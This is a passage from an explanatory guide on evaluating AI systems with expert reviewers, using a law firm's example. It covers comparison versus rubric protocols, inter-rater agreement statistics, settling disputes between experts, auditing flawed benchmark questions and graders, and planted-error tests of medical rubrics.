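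Asking reviewers for their reasons recovers some of the lost detail, but only what they noticed. At Harvey, each lawyer explains their vote, and staff sort the explanations into four main groups: alignment, trust, presentation and intelligence. The staff found that "deep research" models, which write long and detailed reports, often lose overall but do well on intelligence.

### Running either protocol fairly

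**Reviewers should not know which system wrote an answer.** This matters as much for rubric scores as for votes. Certera AI, a public site where vetted lawyers vote on legal answers, hides the systems' names so that votes depend on the answer rather than the brand, according to LawNext's *Percipient Launches Certera AI* (2026). Reviewers may still recognise a version that always opens with the same phrase or ends with a table. The firm can therefore put all answers into one template, much as Yang and colleagues gave every quality level the same formatting instructions.

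The firm should randomise both the order of the cases and which answer appears first. Position seems to affect people only slightly. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, human judges showed almost no preference for either position, though they clearly preferred longer responses. Some automated judges are more sensitive to order, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

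**Answer length.** Scoring answers instead of comparing them does not remove the effect of length. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of automated judges in medicine, found that longer answers got both better ranks and higher rubric scores. Comparisons may even be more vulnerable to irrelevant features. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) added such features to answers and found that automated judges changed their preferences more often when comparing than when scoring. The firm could ask both versions for answers of about the same length, but that would hide a real difference if one version is naturally long-winded. A simple alternative is to split the results by which version gave the longer answer. If the new version wins 60 of 100 cases but loses most of those where its answer is shorter, a lawyer should reread some of the wins before anyone calls it an improvement.

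**Experts should be able to skip work outside their field.** In JudgmentBench, lawyers skipped one task, a summary of a credit agreement for a stock-market filing, 22% of the time, but never skipped some others. A lawyer who skipped a rubric task got another rubric task next, so skipping didn't let lawyers switch protocols. Without that rule, they might have avoided the slower protocol. The firm should record skips, because a case that everyone skips needs a different expert.

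**A comparison needs a rule for ties.** JudgmentBench did not allow them, so that every vote would give some information, while Harvey lets lawyers say they have no preference. For a release decision, I would also ask after each comparison whether either answer is fit to send. This takes little extra time and at least flags the pairs in which both answers fail, although a quick look may miss an error that is hard to spot.

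### Which protocol to use

| The firm's question | Protocol | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is this version good enough to release? | Rubric, with essential criteria | The answer depends on a fixed standard, not on another version |
| Did the update break anything? | Rubric, on the same cases as before | The marks show which criterion the new version now fails |
| Which of two acceptable versions do lawyers prefer? | Comparison | It takes in tone, judgment and clarity, which are hard to list |
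| Which of six models deserves a closer look? | Comparison, with a Bradley-Terry ranking | It is quick and needs no new rubric |
| Why do lawyers prefer one version? | Comparison with reasons, then the rubric | The reasons suggest causes, and the criteria help to check them |

For most releases the firm will want both protocols. The rubric is more important and should come first, to rule out versions that fail on essentials, followed by comparisons among those that remain. The cases on which the two protocols disagree are worth an expert's time. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), annotators write a rubric, an automatic method scores the answers, and a person then checks each preference against the rubric. The benchmark keeps only the pairs on which the person and the scores agree. This produces clean data, but a firm that did the same would lose its best evidence of what is wrong with the rubric.

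## Measuring and settling disagreement between experts

When two associates mark the same answers separately, the firm can count how often they agree. The percentage of agreement is a poor summary, because two people who pass almost everything will agree most of the time by chance. A disagreement may come from a slip, an unclear criterion, a gap in the case or a real difference of opinion, and each needs a different remedy.

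### Cohen's kappa and related measures

Suppose the associates mark 100 criteria in January and another 100 in June, and agree on 90 both times:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark "met" | 85 | 45 |
| Both mark "not met" | 5 | 45 |
| Only the first associate marks "met" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second associate marks "met" | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
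| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Chance agreement depends on how often each associate marks a criterion as met. In January that was 90% of the time for both. If they had given out those marks at random, both would have said "met" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and "not met" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), for a total of 82%. In June each marked half the criteria as met, so chance agreement was 25% + 25%, or 50%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement on chance that the associates achieved:

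κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For January this gives 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. For June it gives 0.40/0.50, or 0.80.

Agreement was 90% in both months, but January's lower score is a useful warning. In January each associate failed ten criteria, and the other passed five of those ten. Failures decide whether the firm releases a version, and half of those each associate recorded that month depended on who did the marking. In June each associate recorded 50 failures, and they agreed on 45 of them.

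Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of criteria marked as met. For January that is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, so AC1 is 0.72/0.82, or 0.88. For June it is 0.80, the same as kappa. AC1 is worth reporting alongside kappa when one mark is much more common than the other.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) shows why. Two people judged whether AI customer-service agents had followed company policy in 120 conversations, and agreed on 65.0% of them. They then met once and decided, among other things, to count an agent as compliant if it corrected its own mistake before the conversation ended. When they separately judged all 120 again, they agreed on 74.2%. AC1 rose from 0.315 to 0.595, but kappa fell slightly, from 0.317 to 0.306. Each person was now saying "yes" in at least 69% of conversations, so the chance agreement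 used to calculate kappa had risen more than actual agreement. Someone who saw only kappa would conclude that the meeting had achieved nothing, and someone who saw only AC1 would conclude that it had been a great success, so the firm should keep the four counts as well.

Kappa becomes unstable when nearly all the marks are the same. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated legal text written by a language model and gave most of it scores close to the maximum of 5. The paper therefore relies on AC2, a version of AC1 for scales, which was at least 0.93 throughout. The annotators clearly agreed about good work, but they saw too little bad work to show whether they would agree about that too.

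Krippendorff's alpha is the better choice when there are more than two raters, when some raters skip items, or when the marks form a scale. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For the January marks it is about 0.45, so it is as sensitive to lopsided marks as kappa.

No single threshold for these statistics suits every purpose. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts rated each excerpt of technical documentation for compliance with the EU's AI Act. Agreement between them, measured by alpha, was 0.651, which the paper considers too low for strong conclusions. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) reported a kappa of 0.65 for whether a court's reasoning was formalistic, and called it "substantial agreement", following a scale from 1977. It also notes that many studies of legal language processing use only one annotator or report no agreement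 at all.

The firm can check whether the disagreement affects a release decision by calculating the result separately from each associate's marks. If one associate passes 80 cases and the other passes 71, the system meets a pass mark of 75 on only one associate's marks, so the firm can't apply that pass mark until the two have settled their differences.

### Fixing the cases before replacing the experts

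Experts may disagree because one of them is too strict or too lenient. Borgohain and Mariathas tested this explanation in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (February 2026), using HealthBench, a large dataset for evaluating medical AI. They analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. In each, a physician decided whether one chatbot response met one criterion. Usually two physicians judged each item, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 items.

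A statistical model split the variance in the marks into three parts:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which physician did the marking | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else, at the level of the individual item | 81.8% |

If some physicians had been generally stricter than others, the first figure would have been much higher. Dropping the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

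The 81.8% includes real differences in quality between responses as well as disagreement between physicians. When pairs of physicians disagree on 22% of items, their disagreement contributes about 0.11 of the total variance of 0.18, or roughly 60%. The rest of the 81.8%, a little over 20% of the total, reflects real differences between responses judged against the same criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas also modelled the disagreement and found that the choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it. Most disputes arose from the particular combination of response and criterion.

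Some of the conversations had tags from a separate group process in which physicians agreed on what kind of uncertainty each one contained:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Items | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed 28.0% of the time when context was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous, and 13.2% of the time when there was no uncertainty, an odds ratio of 2.55. Genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.01). Presumably physicians can agree that a response deals sensibly with an open medical question, but agree less often when each has to guess the missing facts.

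A firm whose associates disagree should therefore reread the case before looking for new associates. In the haulage case, one associate might approve of asking for 150% of a year's fees while the other thinks the haulier would walk away. The partner's note leaves out whether other hauliers have offered to do the work. If it included two other quotes, the associates might well agree. If the note is vague on purpose, as part of the test, the author can leave it unchanged and tell the markers how to treat an answer that makes an assumption instead of asking.

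Better-written cases will not remove most disagreement. The type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Even with missing context they agreed on 72% of items, so knowing the type barely helps predict whether they will disagree on a given item. The possible gain is still larger than one would expect from the 3.4%. If clearer writing cut the disagreement rate for items with missing context from 28.0% to 13.2%, about 500 of the roughly 1,640 disagreements in the table would disappear, leaving more than two thirds. But nobody has tried this, and the conversations with missing context may differ from the rest in other ways.

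Some of those disagreements may arise because individual physicians are inconsistent. No physician in the data judged the same item twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not measure this. They cite a study in which pathologists reviewed the same breast biopsies twice and, for borderline abnormal cells, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Individual experts also matter more on a small panel than among 186 physicians. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) had five annotators judge whether simplified legal text kept its legal meaning. Their agreement was barely above chance (alpha = 0.10), and two of the five regularly differed from the other three. If one associate fails most of what everyone else passes, as the strict psychiatrist did on boundaries, the owner should ask that associate what standard they are using.

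### When two groups of physicians marked the same answers

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of Chinese physicians. One had 90 members, including 80 residents, who are still in training, and the other had 45 members and no residents. Each group marked answers from 11 models to the same 250 cases, using 30 yes-or-no criteria per case, for a total of 82,500 decisions per group.

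The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1. They used one group's marks as the answer key, scored the other group separately on "met" and "not met", and averaged the two scores. The invented marks from January and June would score 0.72 and 0.90. The physicians averaged 0.772, ranging from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on the model. Since each group marked a little over half the criteria as met, 0.772 corresponds to about 77% agreement and a kappa of about 0.54. The physicians in HealthBench agreed about as often, but they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so their kappa would be a little under 0.4.

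The wording of an answer greatly affected how much physicians agreed on its grading. In one case, a patient with long-standing diabetes had chest tightness, near-fainting and a blood pressure of 160/98. Physicians graded two models' answers to this case against the same criteria. Agreement was 0.921 on the answer from Grok 4.1 Fast but 0.253 on the answer from Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests that one group passed most of what the other failed. According to Zheng and colleagues, the Claude answer was medically plausible but left several points implicit or general. The physicians disagreed about whether that was enough to meet criteria that required, for instance, a specific threshold for seeking emergency care.

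A note for the marker can settle much of this in advance by stating whether implied advice counts. The haulage rubric, for example, includes a note that "Review Schedule 3" does not pass. The study can't show whether seniority affects marking, because the groups may have differed in other ways. It also compares whole groups, so it doesn't show how often two individual physicians would agree.

### A procedure for settling disputes

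Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, an August report on Thomson Reuters' language models for legal and other professional work, set out a workflow for expert marking in an appendix. They say it has worked well in practice but do not report how much each step improved agreement. Its main rules are that experts mark alone before they talk, and that afterwards they discuss only the items in dispute. With some additions from other projects, the law firm could proceed like this:

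1. **Joint training.** The specialist takes both associates through the rubric and one practice case that is not in the set. Someone first checks the instructions for undefined terms and missing edge cases. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis of published instructions for human evaluation in which 77% had at least one such fault.
2. **A pilot.** Each associate marks the same dozen answers alone. The specialist picks awkward ones, such as an answer that gives the £4,000 in a table but ignores it in the advice. The associates then compare marks, and the specialist revises the notes.
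3. **Independent rating.** The associates mark the full set without discussing it and without knowing which version wrote each answer. The engineer calculates agreement from these first marks. After discussion it would be close to 100% and show very little.
4. **Targeted reconciliation.** The associates meet about the criteria they marked differently, and each points to the passage that led to their mark. Slips should be quick to settle. *KnowVis* (2026), a project that rated images on five-point scales, reviewed only the ratings that differed by more than one point, which were 12.81% of the total.
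5. **Adjudication.** If the associates still disagree, the commercial partner reads the answer and both sets of reasons and decides. Chen and colleagues want a neutral expert in this role, named in advance, so that the more persistent of the two does not win by default. They also prefer a reconciled mark to a majority vote.
6. **A record of reasons.** The engineer keeps the first marks, the reasons, the decision and any change to the rubric. If the partner has made a new rule, the associates apply it to every answer it affects.

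The policy study involving AI customer-service agents had no separate adjudicator. Its two annotators met to settle 80 of their 360 labels, wrote down their reasons and kept the original labels. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only the labels the annotators had agreed on from the start, the main conclusions held. The firm can run the same check when deciding whether to release a new version. If the version passes only because of marks on which the associates first disagreed, the partner should know before approving it.

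The firm also needs to decide when to stop repeating rounds of marking. *ShiJianBench* (2026), an evaluation of AI investment advisers, repeated its pilot until agreement was stable. The policy study allowed one pre-planned meeting about the criteria, but no repeat rounds to reach a target. These approaches are compatible because a pilot is for practice, whereas if the associates re-marked the real set until kappa reached 0.80, they would mostly be learning each other's habits. ShiJianBench tested for this by having two new people mark a tenth of the data from the written instructions, which showed whether the instructions worked for someone who had not been at the meetings.

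### Should the experts have to agree?

The case for consensus is practical, since the firm has to make a release decision and a client expects one letter of advice. If the firm kept every pair of conflicting marks, it would treat slips and misreadings as professional opinions.

But a forced consensus can hide a real difference of opinion. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two annotators trained in French civil law judged whether a court had applied an article of law without citing it. They agreed on 66.6% of passages (kappa 0.33), close to the 66.2% that JudgmentBench found among lawyers choosing between answers. A third annotator reviewed the 339 passages on which the first two disagreed. The paper treats these disputes as a sign of genuine ambiguity and compares them to what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the "penumbra" of a legal concept, the borderline cases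 where it is uncertain whether the concept applies. A single label would hide that uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas raise a similar objection in medicine, that if only one correct answer is recorded, nobody can tell whether a model made a mistake or gave an answer that a minority of physicians support.

Both arguments are sound, but disagreement alone is weak evidence of ambiguity. Genuine ambiguity made no difference to how often the HealthBench physicians disagreed, and some of the 339 French disputes were probably careless errors. *JUDGEBERT* is even less convincing in arguing that an alpha of 0.10 is not a problem because it reflects the complexity of the task. When the same two people keep disagreeing with the same three, the two groups are more likely to be using different standards.

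A reasonable compromise is to insist on agreement about what a criterion means and what an answer contains, but not about unsettled law. The partner can mark a dispute as contested if both experts understand the criterion in the same way, no missing fact would settle the matter, and each accepts that a competent lawyer could take the other view. The haulage case could produce such a dispute if the assistant advised that a court would probably enforce the sole-remedy wording:

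| What to store | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Would a court enforce the sole-remedy wording? |
| First marks | Lawyer A: advice correct. Lawyer B: advice wrong. |
| A's reason | Two businesses of similar size negotiated the agreement with legal advice. |
| B's reason | £4,000 a month is tiny compared with what late deliveries could cost. |
| Facts checked | Both lawyers had the full agreement and the history of the negotiations. |
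| Decision | Contested. The partner finds both views defensible. |
| Marking rule | Pass either view if the answer gives reasons and mentions the risk. Fail an answer that presents either view as certain. |
| When to review | After a relevant court decision |

The marking rule lets the firm keep the case in the set without treating the law as settled. Sometimes no rule can accommodate both views, for example when one expert thinks a warning is essential and the other thinks it would mislead the client. The firm can then report a range. If the assistant passes 80 of 100 cases when every contested mark counts against it and 86 when they all count in its favour, it meets a pass mark of 75 either way. If the pass mark is 85, the owner has to choose a view and should record it as the firm's policy, not as the correct answer.

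### Why high agreement is not enough

Two associates marking with only the clause 14 rows of the haulage rubric would probably agree on every mark, but neither would notice that an answer had missed Schedule 3.

A firm can easily raise agreement between experts by dropping the criteria they disagree on. Enguehard and colleagues found that lawyers agreed more about correctness (0.88, up from 0.77, as reported by Nagl) when software had already split an answer into separate points, but agreement about relevance remained low. Dropping relevance from the rubric would raise the overall agreement score, but clients still need to know which true statements matter.

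Shared materials can also produce agreement. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the authors checked answers to questions about statutes and reached a kappa of 0.88. According to the paper, the task did not require specialised legal knowledge because they had the official answers and the relevant documents in front of them. Their agreement shows that they could compare an answer with the official one. If the official answers had been wrong, they would probably have made the same mistakes.

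Annotators can also share an interpretation that differs from someone else's. In *GANDR* (2026), two annotators rated legal answers from 1 to 5 with a weighted kappa of 0.979, but both gave a 5 to every answer that an automated judge had scored 4. Their near-perfect agreement doesn't show whether they or the judge correctly distinguished a 4 from a 5.

Reconciliation covers only the marks on which the associates differ, so it misses errors that both make. The specialist should therefore also check a small random sample of the marks on which they agreed, consulting the contract but not the associates' reasons.

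## Testing the evaluation set before relying on it

A failed test case can mean that the system made a mistake, that the grader rejected a good answer, or that the question or its reference answer is flawed. The firm has to tell these apart before relying on a score, because each needs a different fix.

Suppose an answer to the haulage case loses the mark for the maximum service credit. The assistant may have worked out the wrong figure. Or it may have written "5% of the monthly fee", which the rubric allows, and an associate failed it anyway. Or the specialist may have raised the fee from £80,000 to £90,000 to disguise the client's contract, and forgotten to change £4,000 to £4,500 in the rubric. Correct answers would then fail every time, both associates would agree that they fail, and an engineer who tried to fix the apparent mistake would make the assistant worse.

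### How physicists re-examined six benchmarks

Physicists who use the best models tend to rate them more highly than their physics benchmark scores would suggest. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) audited six benchmarks to find out why, using only text questions with a definite final answer. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics draw on existing exercises or pose problems of similar difficulty. Experts wrote new questions for the other three: CMT-Benchmark, on condensed matter theory; CritPt, on research-level physics; and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very hard test across academic subjects, of which the audit used only the physics part.

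For HLE-Physics and the three exercise-based benchmarks, the audit went like this:

1. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol tried 502 questions, up to five times each on two of the benchmarks and once each on the other two. The original graders rejected every attempt at 250 of them.
2. Physics PhD students picked their area of expertise and received rejected questions from it. They could skip up to 15 that they did not feel able to judge. For each question they saw the reference solution, the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI.
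3. They first decided whether the question was well posed and the reference correct. If either was at fault, they recorded a benchmark error. Otherwise they checked the model's answer, accepting any equivalent form, and recorded a model error or a grader error.
4. Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and one student reviewed the other 54. A third reviewer settled the 56 cases on which two students disagreed.
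5. The team dropped the defective questions and ran the models again on the rest, with a language model as the grader.

For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed every question they took on, whether or not a model had answered it correctly. Each question had one reviewer, who sketched an approach before reading the reference solution and then repaired the question or the solution where possible. CritPt's official solutions are not public, so the reviewers wrote their own. The team had enough specialists for 56 of CritPt's 70 challenges.

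| Benchmark | Questions before and after | GPT-5.6-Sol before | GPT-5.6-Sol after | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 30 | Unknown | 2 |
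| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 21 | Unknown | 5 |

The scores are averages over four attempts, except for CritPt's first score, which Artificial Analysis had published as an average over five.

The reviewers attributed 143 of the 250 rejected questions to defective questions or references, 95 to the graders and only 12 to the model. Many of the grader errors were trivial. On a PHYBench question about the tension in a rope, the model answered P/(3√6) and the reference was √6P/18. These expressions are equal, but the software compared how they were written and gave the model's answer a score of zero.

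Some errors in reference answers were easy to spot. An HLE question about the angles between stars asked for the ratio of two values of 1 − cos θ, and the reference answer was −√2. Neither value can be negative, so a physicist could tell that the answer was wrong without solving the problem. Other questions were incomplete. A CritPt challenge asked for an energy without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and the two give results that differ by a factor of four.

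The reviewers' labels are less certain than they look in the table. Two students reviewing the same question disagreed 29% of the time. But in 34 of those 56 disagreements, one student blamed the benchmark and the other the grader, so neither blamed the model. Even if the other 22 were all model errors, there would be at most 34 model errors in 250. The AI's preliminary review is a greater worry because it may have steered both students towards the same mistake. The specialists on CMT-Benchmark and CritPt were less exposed to the reference solution's influence because they sketched their own approach first, but they had no second reviewer.

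The model may also have been wrong in cases labelled as benchmark errors. Reviewers gave each case a single label, and a defect in the question took precedence over a wrong answer.

### Comparing scores from before and after

The scores from before and after the audit mostly come from different questions. HLE-Physics shrank from 202 questions to 116. CMT-Benchmark lost only one, but the experts repaired 29 of the remaining 49, sometimes by stating an assumption the original had left out. Ansari and colleagues say the repairs did not simplify the physics, but stating a missing assumption may still save the model a step.

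On HLE-Physics, dropping questions could explain the whole rise. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions amounts to about 95.5 correct answers. If none of them came from the 86 dropped questions, the same answers would score 82% on the remaining 116, more than the 78.7% the model scored when rerun. The rise is therefore weak evidence of how the model would do on repaired versions of those 86 questions. Ansari and colleagues report that the model had often solved such questions correctly and failed only because the reference answer was wrong.

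On CritPt, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 audited challenges before any repairs, when the team marked it against the reviewers' solutions. If it had failed all 14 of the others, it would still have scored 66% overall, twice the published figure, so the choice of questions can't explain the gap. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, but the official solutions and the marks for each question are not available to check. Reviewers could also use AI tools, so some of their solutions may share a model's mistakes.

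### Why auditing only the failures inflates a score

Reviewing only the failures saves expert time, and it is what most people would do first. It also biases the result, as an invented case shows. A system passes 120 of 200 items and fails 80, and a fifth of each group is defective:

| Items kept | Passes | Failures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| All except the 16 defective failures | 120 | 64 | 65% |
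| All except the 40 defective items | 96 | 64 | 60% |

The defects did not affect the original score because they were equally common in both groups. The five-point gain comes entirely from looking for them in only one group. This kind of audit also misses bad answers that the grader accepted, so it can raise a score but never lower it.

The problem affects HLE-Physics, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, where nobody reviewed the questions GPT-5.6-Sol had got right. It does not affect CMT-Benchmark or CritPt, where the choice of questions did not depend on the model's answers.

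The effect on HLE-Physics is probably modest, because so few genuine failures remained. In the run that supplied the failures for review, the original grader accepted an answer to 104 questions. Adding the four it had wrongly rejected gives 108 of 116, or 93%. If 60% of the 104 were defective, as on CMT-Benchmark, dropping those as well would leave 46 of 54, or 85%. That is still high, but the calculation counts a question as solved if any attempt succeeded and assumes that the accepted answers to sound questions were right.

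Comparisons between models are more easily distorted. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 20 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro before the audit and slightly above it afterwards. Replacing the faulty grader probably explains most of the change. But the team dropped only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, and kept any defective ones that it had passed and Gemini had failed, which favours GPT-5.6-Sol. A law firm would make the same mistake if it checked for defects only in the questions that the new version of its system failed, removed the defective ones, and then compared the new version with the old one.

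The remedy is to review some passes too. If the firm reviews all 80 failures and a random 30 of the 120 passes, and finds six defective passes, it can estimate that about 24 of the 120 are defective. That estimate is accurate enough to show that the 65% is too high, and it takes less than half the work of reviewing every pass.

### Where defects are most likely to be

Another audit tested whether low scores help identify bad questions. For *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026), 22 bioengineering research groups contributed 380 multiple-choice questions, and 21 models answered them. The researchers then mixed the 20 questions that the fewest models got right with 20 that every model got right. Experts from 17 groups voted to keep, revise or remove each question without knowing which set it came from.

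| | 20 hardest questions | 20 easiest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 4 | 15 |
| Revise | 14 | 5 |
| Remove | 2 | 0 |

Reviewers often attributed faults in the questions to ambiguous wording, superlatives such as "least important", or more than one defensible answer. Ye and colleagues withheld the 21 faulty questions and recalculated the scores on the other 359.

The questions that nearly every model fails are therefore a good place to start an audit, but easier questions need checking too, because a quarter of the 20 easiest also needed work. If the 340 unaudited questions had the same defect rate as those 20, about 85 would be faulty. That rate comes from only 20 questions, so the true number could be much lower or higher.

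In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to review all 2,500 questions in HLE. In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation separately. Several models also attempted each question up to eight times, and the researchers looked closely at questions where the models and experts strongly disagreed. Internal reviewers then approved 668 questions without changes.

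In the second stage, two expert teams independently repaired each item that seemed fixable, starting with the question, then the solution, then the answer. A final reviewer chose between their repairs or combined them, changing as little as possible and preserving what the question was meant to test. This produced 1,143 revised items. The other 689 went into an "uncertain" group, with a note on why nobody could settle them and what kind of specialist might.

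| Status | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verified without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and verified | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The researchers sorted defects into 19 categories: five for the question, ten for the explanation and four for the final answer. Question defects include ambiguity, false premises and missing information. A final answer may be incorrect, incomplete, ambiguous or badly formatted.

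Only about a quarter of HLE passed unchanged, but not all the rest had wrong answers. Across eight models, average scores rose by 7 to 10 percentage points after the revision, and by 30 to 40 points on items where the original question or answer was wrong. If scores on the other items stayed about the same, roughly a quarter of all items probably had errors serious enough to affect marking. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops its own models, so an outside check of the revisions would be useful.

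They also found that a model's confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or reference answer. Agreement between models is an easier signal for the firm to collect. If three strong models from different companies all put the maximum service credit at £4,500 and the rubric has £4,000, the specialist should recheck the fee before marking the models wrong. The models may still share a mistake, so their agreement alone doesn't justify changing the case.

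The uncertain group is also worth copying, because a reviewer who has to choose between "sound" and "defective" will sometimes guess. An English commercial lawyer who is unsure how a Dutch court would read a limitation clause can instead mark the case "uncertain, needs a Dutch lawyer", and the firm can leave it out of the score until one can review it.

### Faults in how tax and policy answers are marked

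Legal benchmarks have similar problems. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (November 2026), Xiao and Cai examined nine benchmarks that require a system to apply written rules to a case, several of them in tax or bankruptcy law. They traced answers back to the rules, ran the marking software and tested it with specially constructed answers.

One of the worst faults was in a LegalBench task that asks how much tax someone owes. The marking software deleted decimal points before reading the number, so it read a correct answer of $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and marked it wrong. When the correct answer was zero, the software rejected every whole number, including zero. For three models, fixing both faults raised the number of accepted answers from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91, without changing any answers or references. The same software would fail a haulage review that gave the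 service credit as "£4,000.00".

RuleArena, another benchmark with tax questions, had errors in its reference answers. A line on the tax form requires the taxpayer to enter zero if a subtraction gives a negative result, but the program that produced the reference answers left the negative number in. In one case it calculated a refund of $387 for someone who owed $703. Applying the rule changed 27 of 300 reference answers and cut the gap between two of the models from 14 accepted answers to four.

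Other faults caused bad work to receive credit. One task in TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office jobs, requires the system to tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai submitted replies with the right totals but the wrong conclusions about the budget, and the replies received full marks. In a tax case from DeonticBench, the reference program counted the taxpayer's father twice and left out the taxpayer. The two errors cancelled, so the total was right and an ordinary check of the answer would not have found them.

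Missing answers can also distort a score. The official scoring software for ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, leaves out any question if the model submits nothing for it. One model, Gemma 4 31B, gave no usable answer to 53 of 285 questions. It scored 58.0% when those questions were left out and 47.2% when they counted as zero.

Xiao and Cai distinguish corrections that only require re-marking old answers from corrections that require new answers. If the firm's specialist corrects £4,000 to £4,500 in the rubric, the engineer can re-mark the saved answers. But if Schedule 3 was missing from the folder, the assistant has to do the task again, because it could not have found the sentence.

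The two researchers used models to help interpret the rules and did not consult domain experts. They chose which cases to examine closely, so their findings show how marking can fail but not how often it does. A tax lawyer might well find other errors, or defend a reference answer they rejected.

### Planting errors to test the rubric

A planted-error test starts from a known mistake, whereas the audits above start from answers that have already been marked. The tester takes a good answer, introduces one error, marks both versions and checks whether the altered one scores lower. If it does not, either the rubric does not penalise the error or the grader has missed it.

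Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, did this on a large scale in medicine. The Oxford team used three sets of medical questions with rubrics: a 500-question sample of HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and part of LiveMedBench. They listed 13 types of clinical error, from wrong doses to invented studies, and made the pairs as follows:

1. OpenAI's o3 answered each question.
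2. Two other models decided which types of error would fit the answer. A dosage error, for example, needs an answer that mentions a drug. Both models had to agree.
3. Another model inserted one error, without seeing the rubric, and left the rest of the answer alone as far as possible.
4. Software checked that the change was small enough, and a further model checked that the error was present, could affect care and read naturally. A failed attempt got one retry before the team discarded it.
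5. An automated judge marked the original and the altered answer separately against the benchmark's own rubric.

Twelve clinicians (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) checked whether such errors mattered. Two of them reviewed each of 117 HealthBench pairs and judged whether the change could alter the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They said it could in 80% of the 234 reviews. The two reviewers agreed on 69% of pairs, and most of the disagreement concerned errors such as invented evidence or overconfidence, which make advice more persuasive without changing it.

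In all three sets, most of the altered answers got exactly the same score as the originals:

| Question set | Pairs | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per question, compared with more than eleven for HealthBench, so its criteria are less likely to cover the altered fact.

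Results varied widely by type of error. The next table gives the results for HealthBench and the share of reviews in which the clinician thought the error could change care. Under-triage means telling a patient to wait when they need medical attention.

| Planted error | Could change care | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 100% | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
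| Wrong treatment | 94% | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% |
| Missed reason not to give a drug | 94% | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% |
| Omitted step or warning | 94% | 33.6% | 55.8% | 10.6% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31.3% | 56.0% | 12.7% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% |
| Wrong threshold, such as a blood-pressure target | 100% | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% |

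The clinicians all agreed that wrong doses and thresholds could change care, but the scores rarely reflected these errors. Someone writing criteria can foresee that an answer about chest pain must include advice to go to hospital, but is unlikely to write a criterion for every number the answer might contain.

Where scores rose after an error was introduced, the rise was presumably mostly noise from marking the two versions separately. If noise lowers scores as often as it raises them, the rubrics detected only about 8% of the wrong doses (the 19.9% where scores fell minus the 11.6% where they rose). A firm that runs this test should mark some unaltered answers twice to measure the noise directly.

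A different grader would have helped somewhat. On a separate set of altered HealthBench answers, scores fell for 31% of pairs with GPT-4.1 as the grader and for 40% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unchanged scores were the most common result with every grader, so the failure to detect the alterations is largely due to the rubrics.

### What extra criteria and fact-checks recovered

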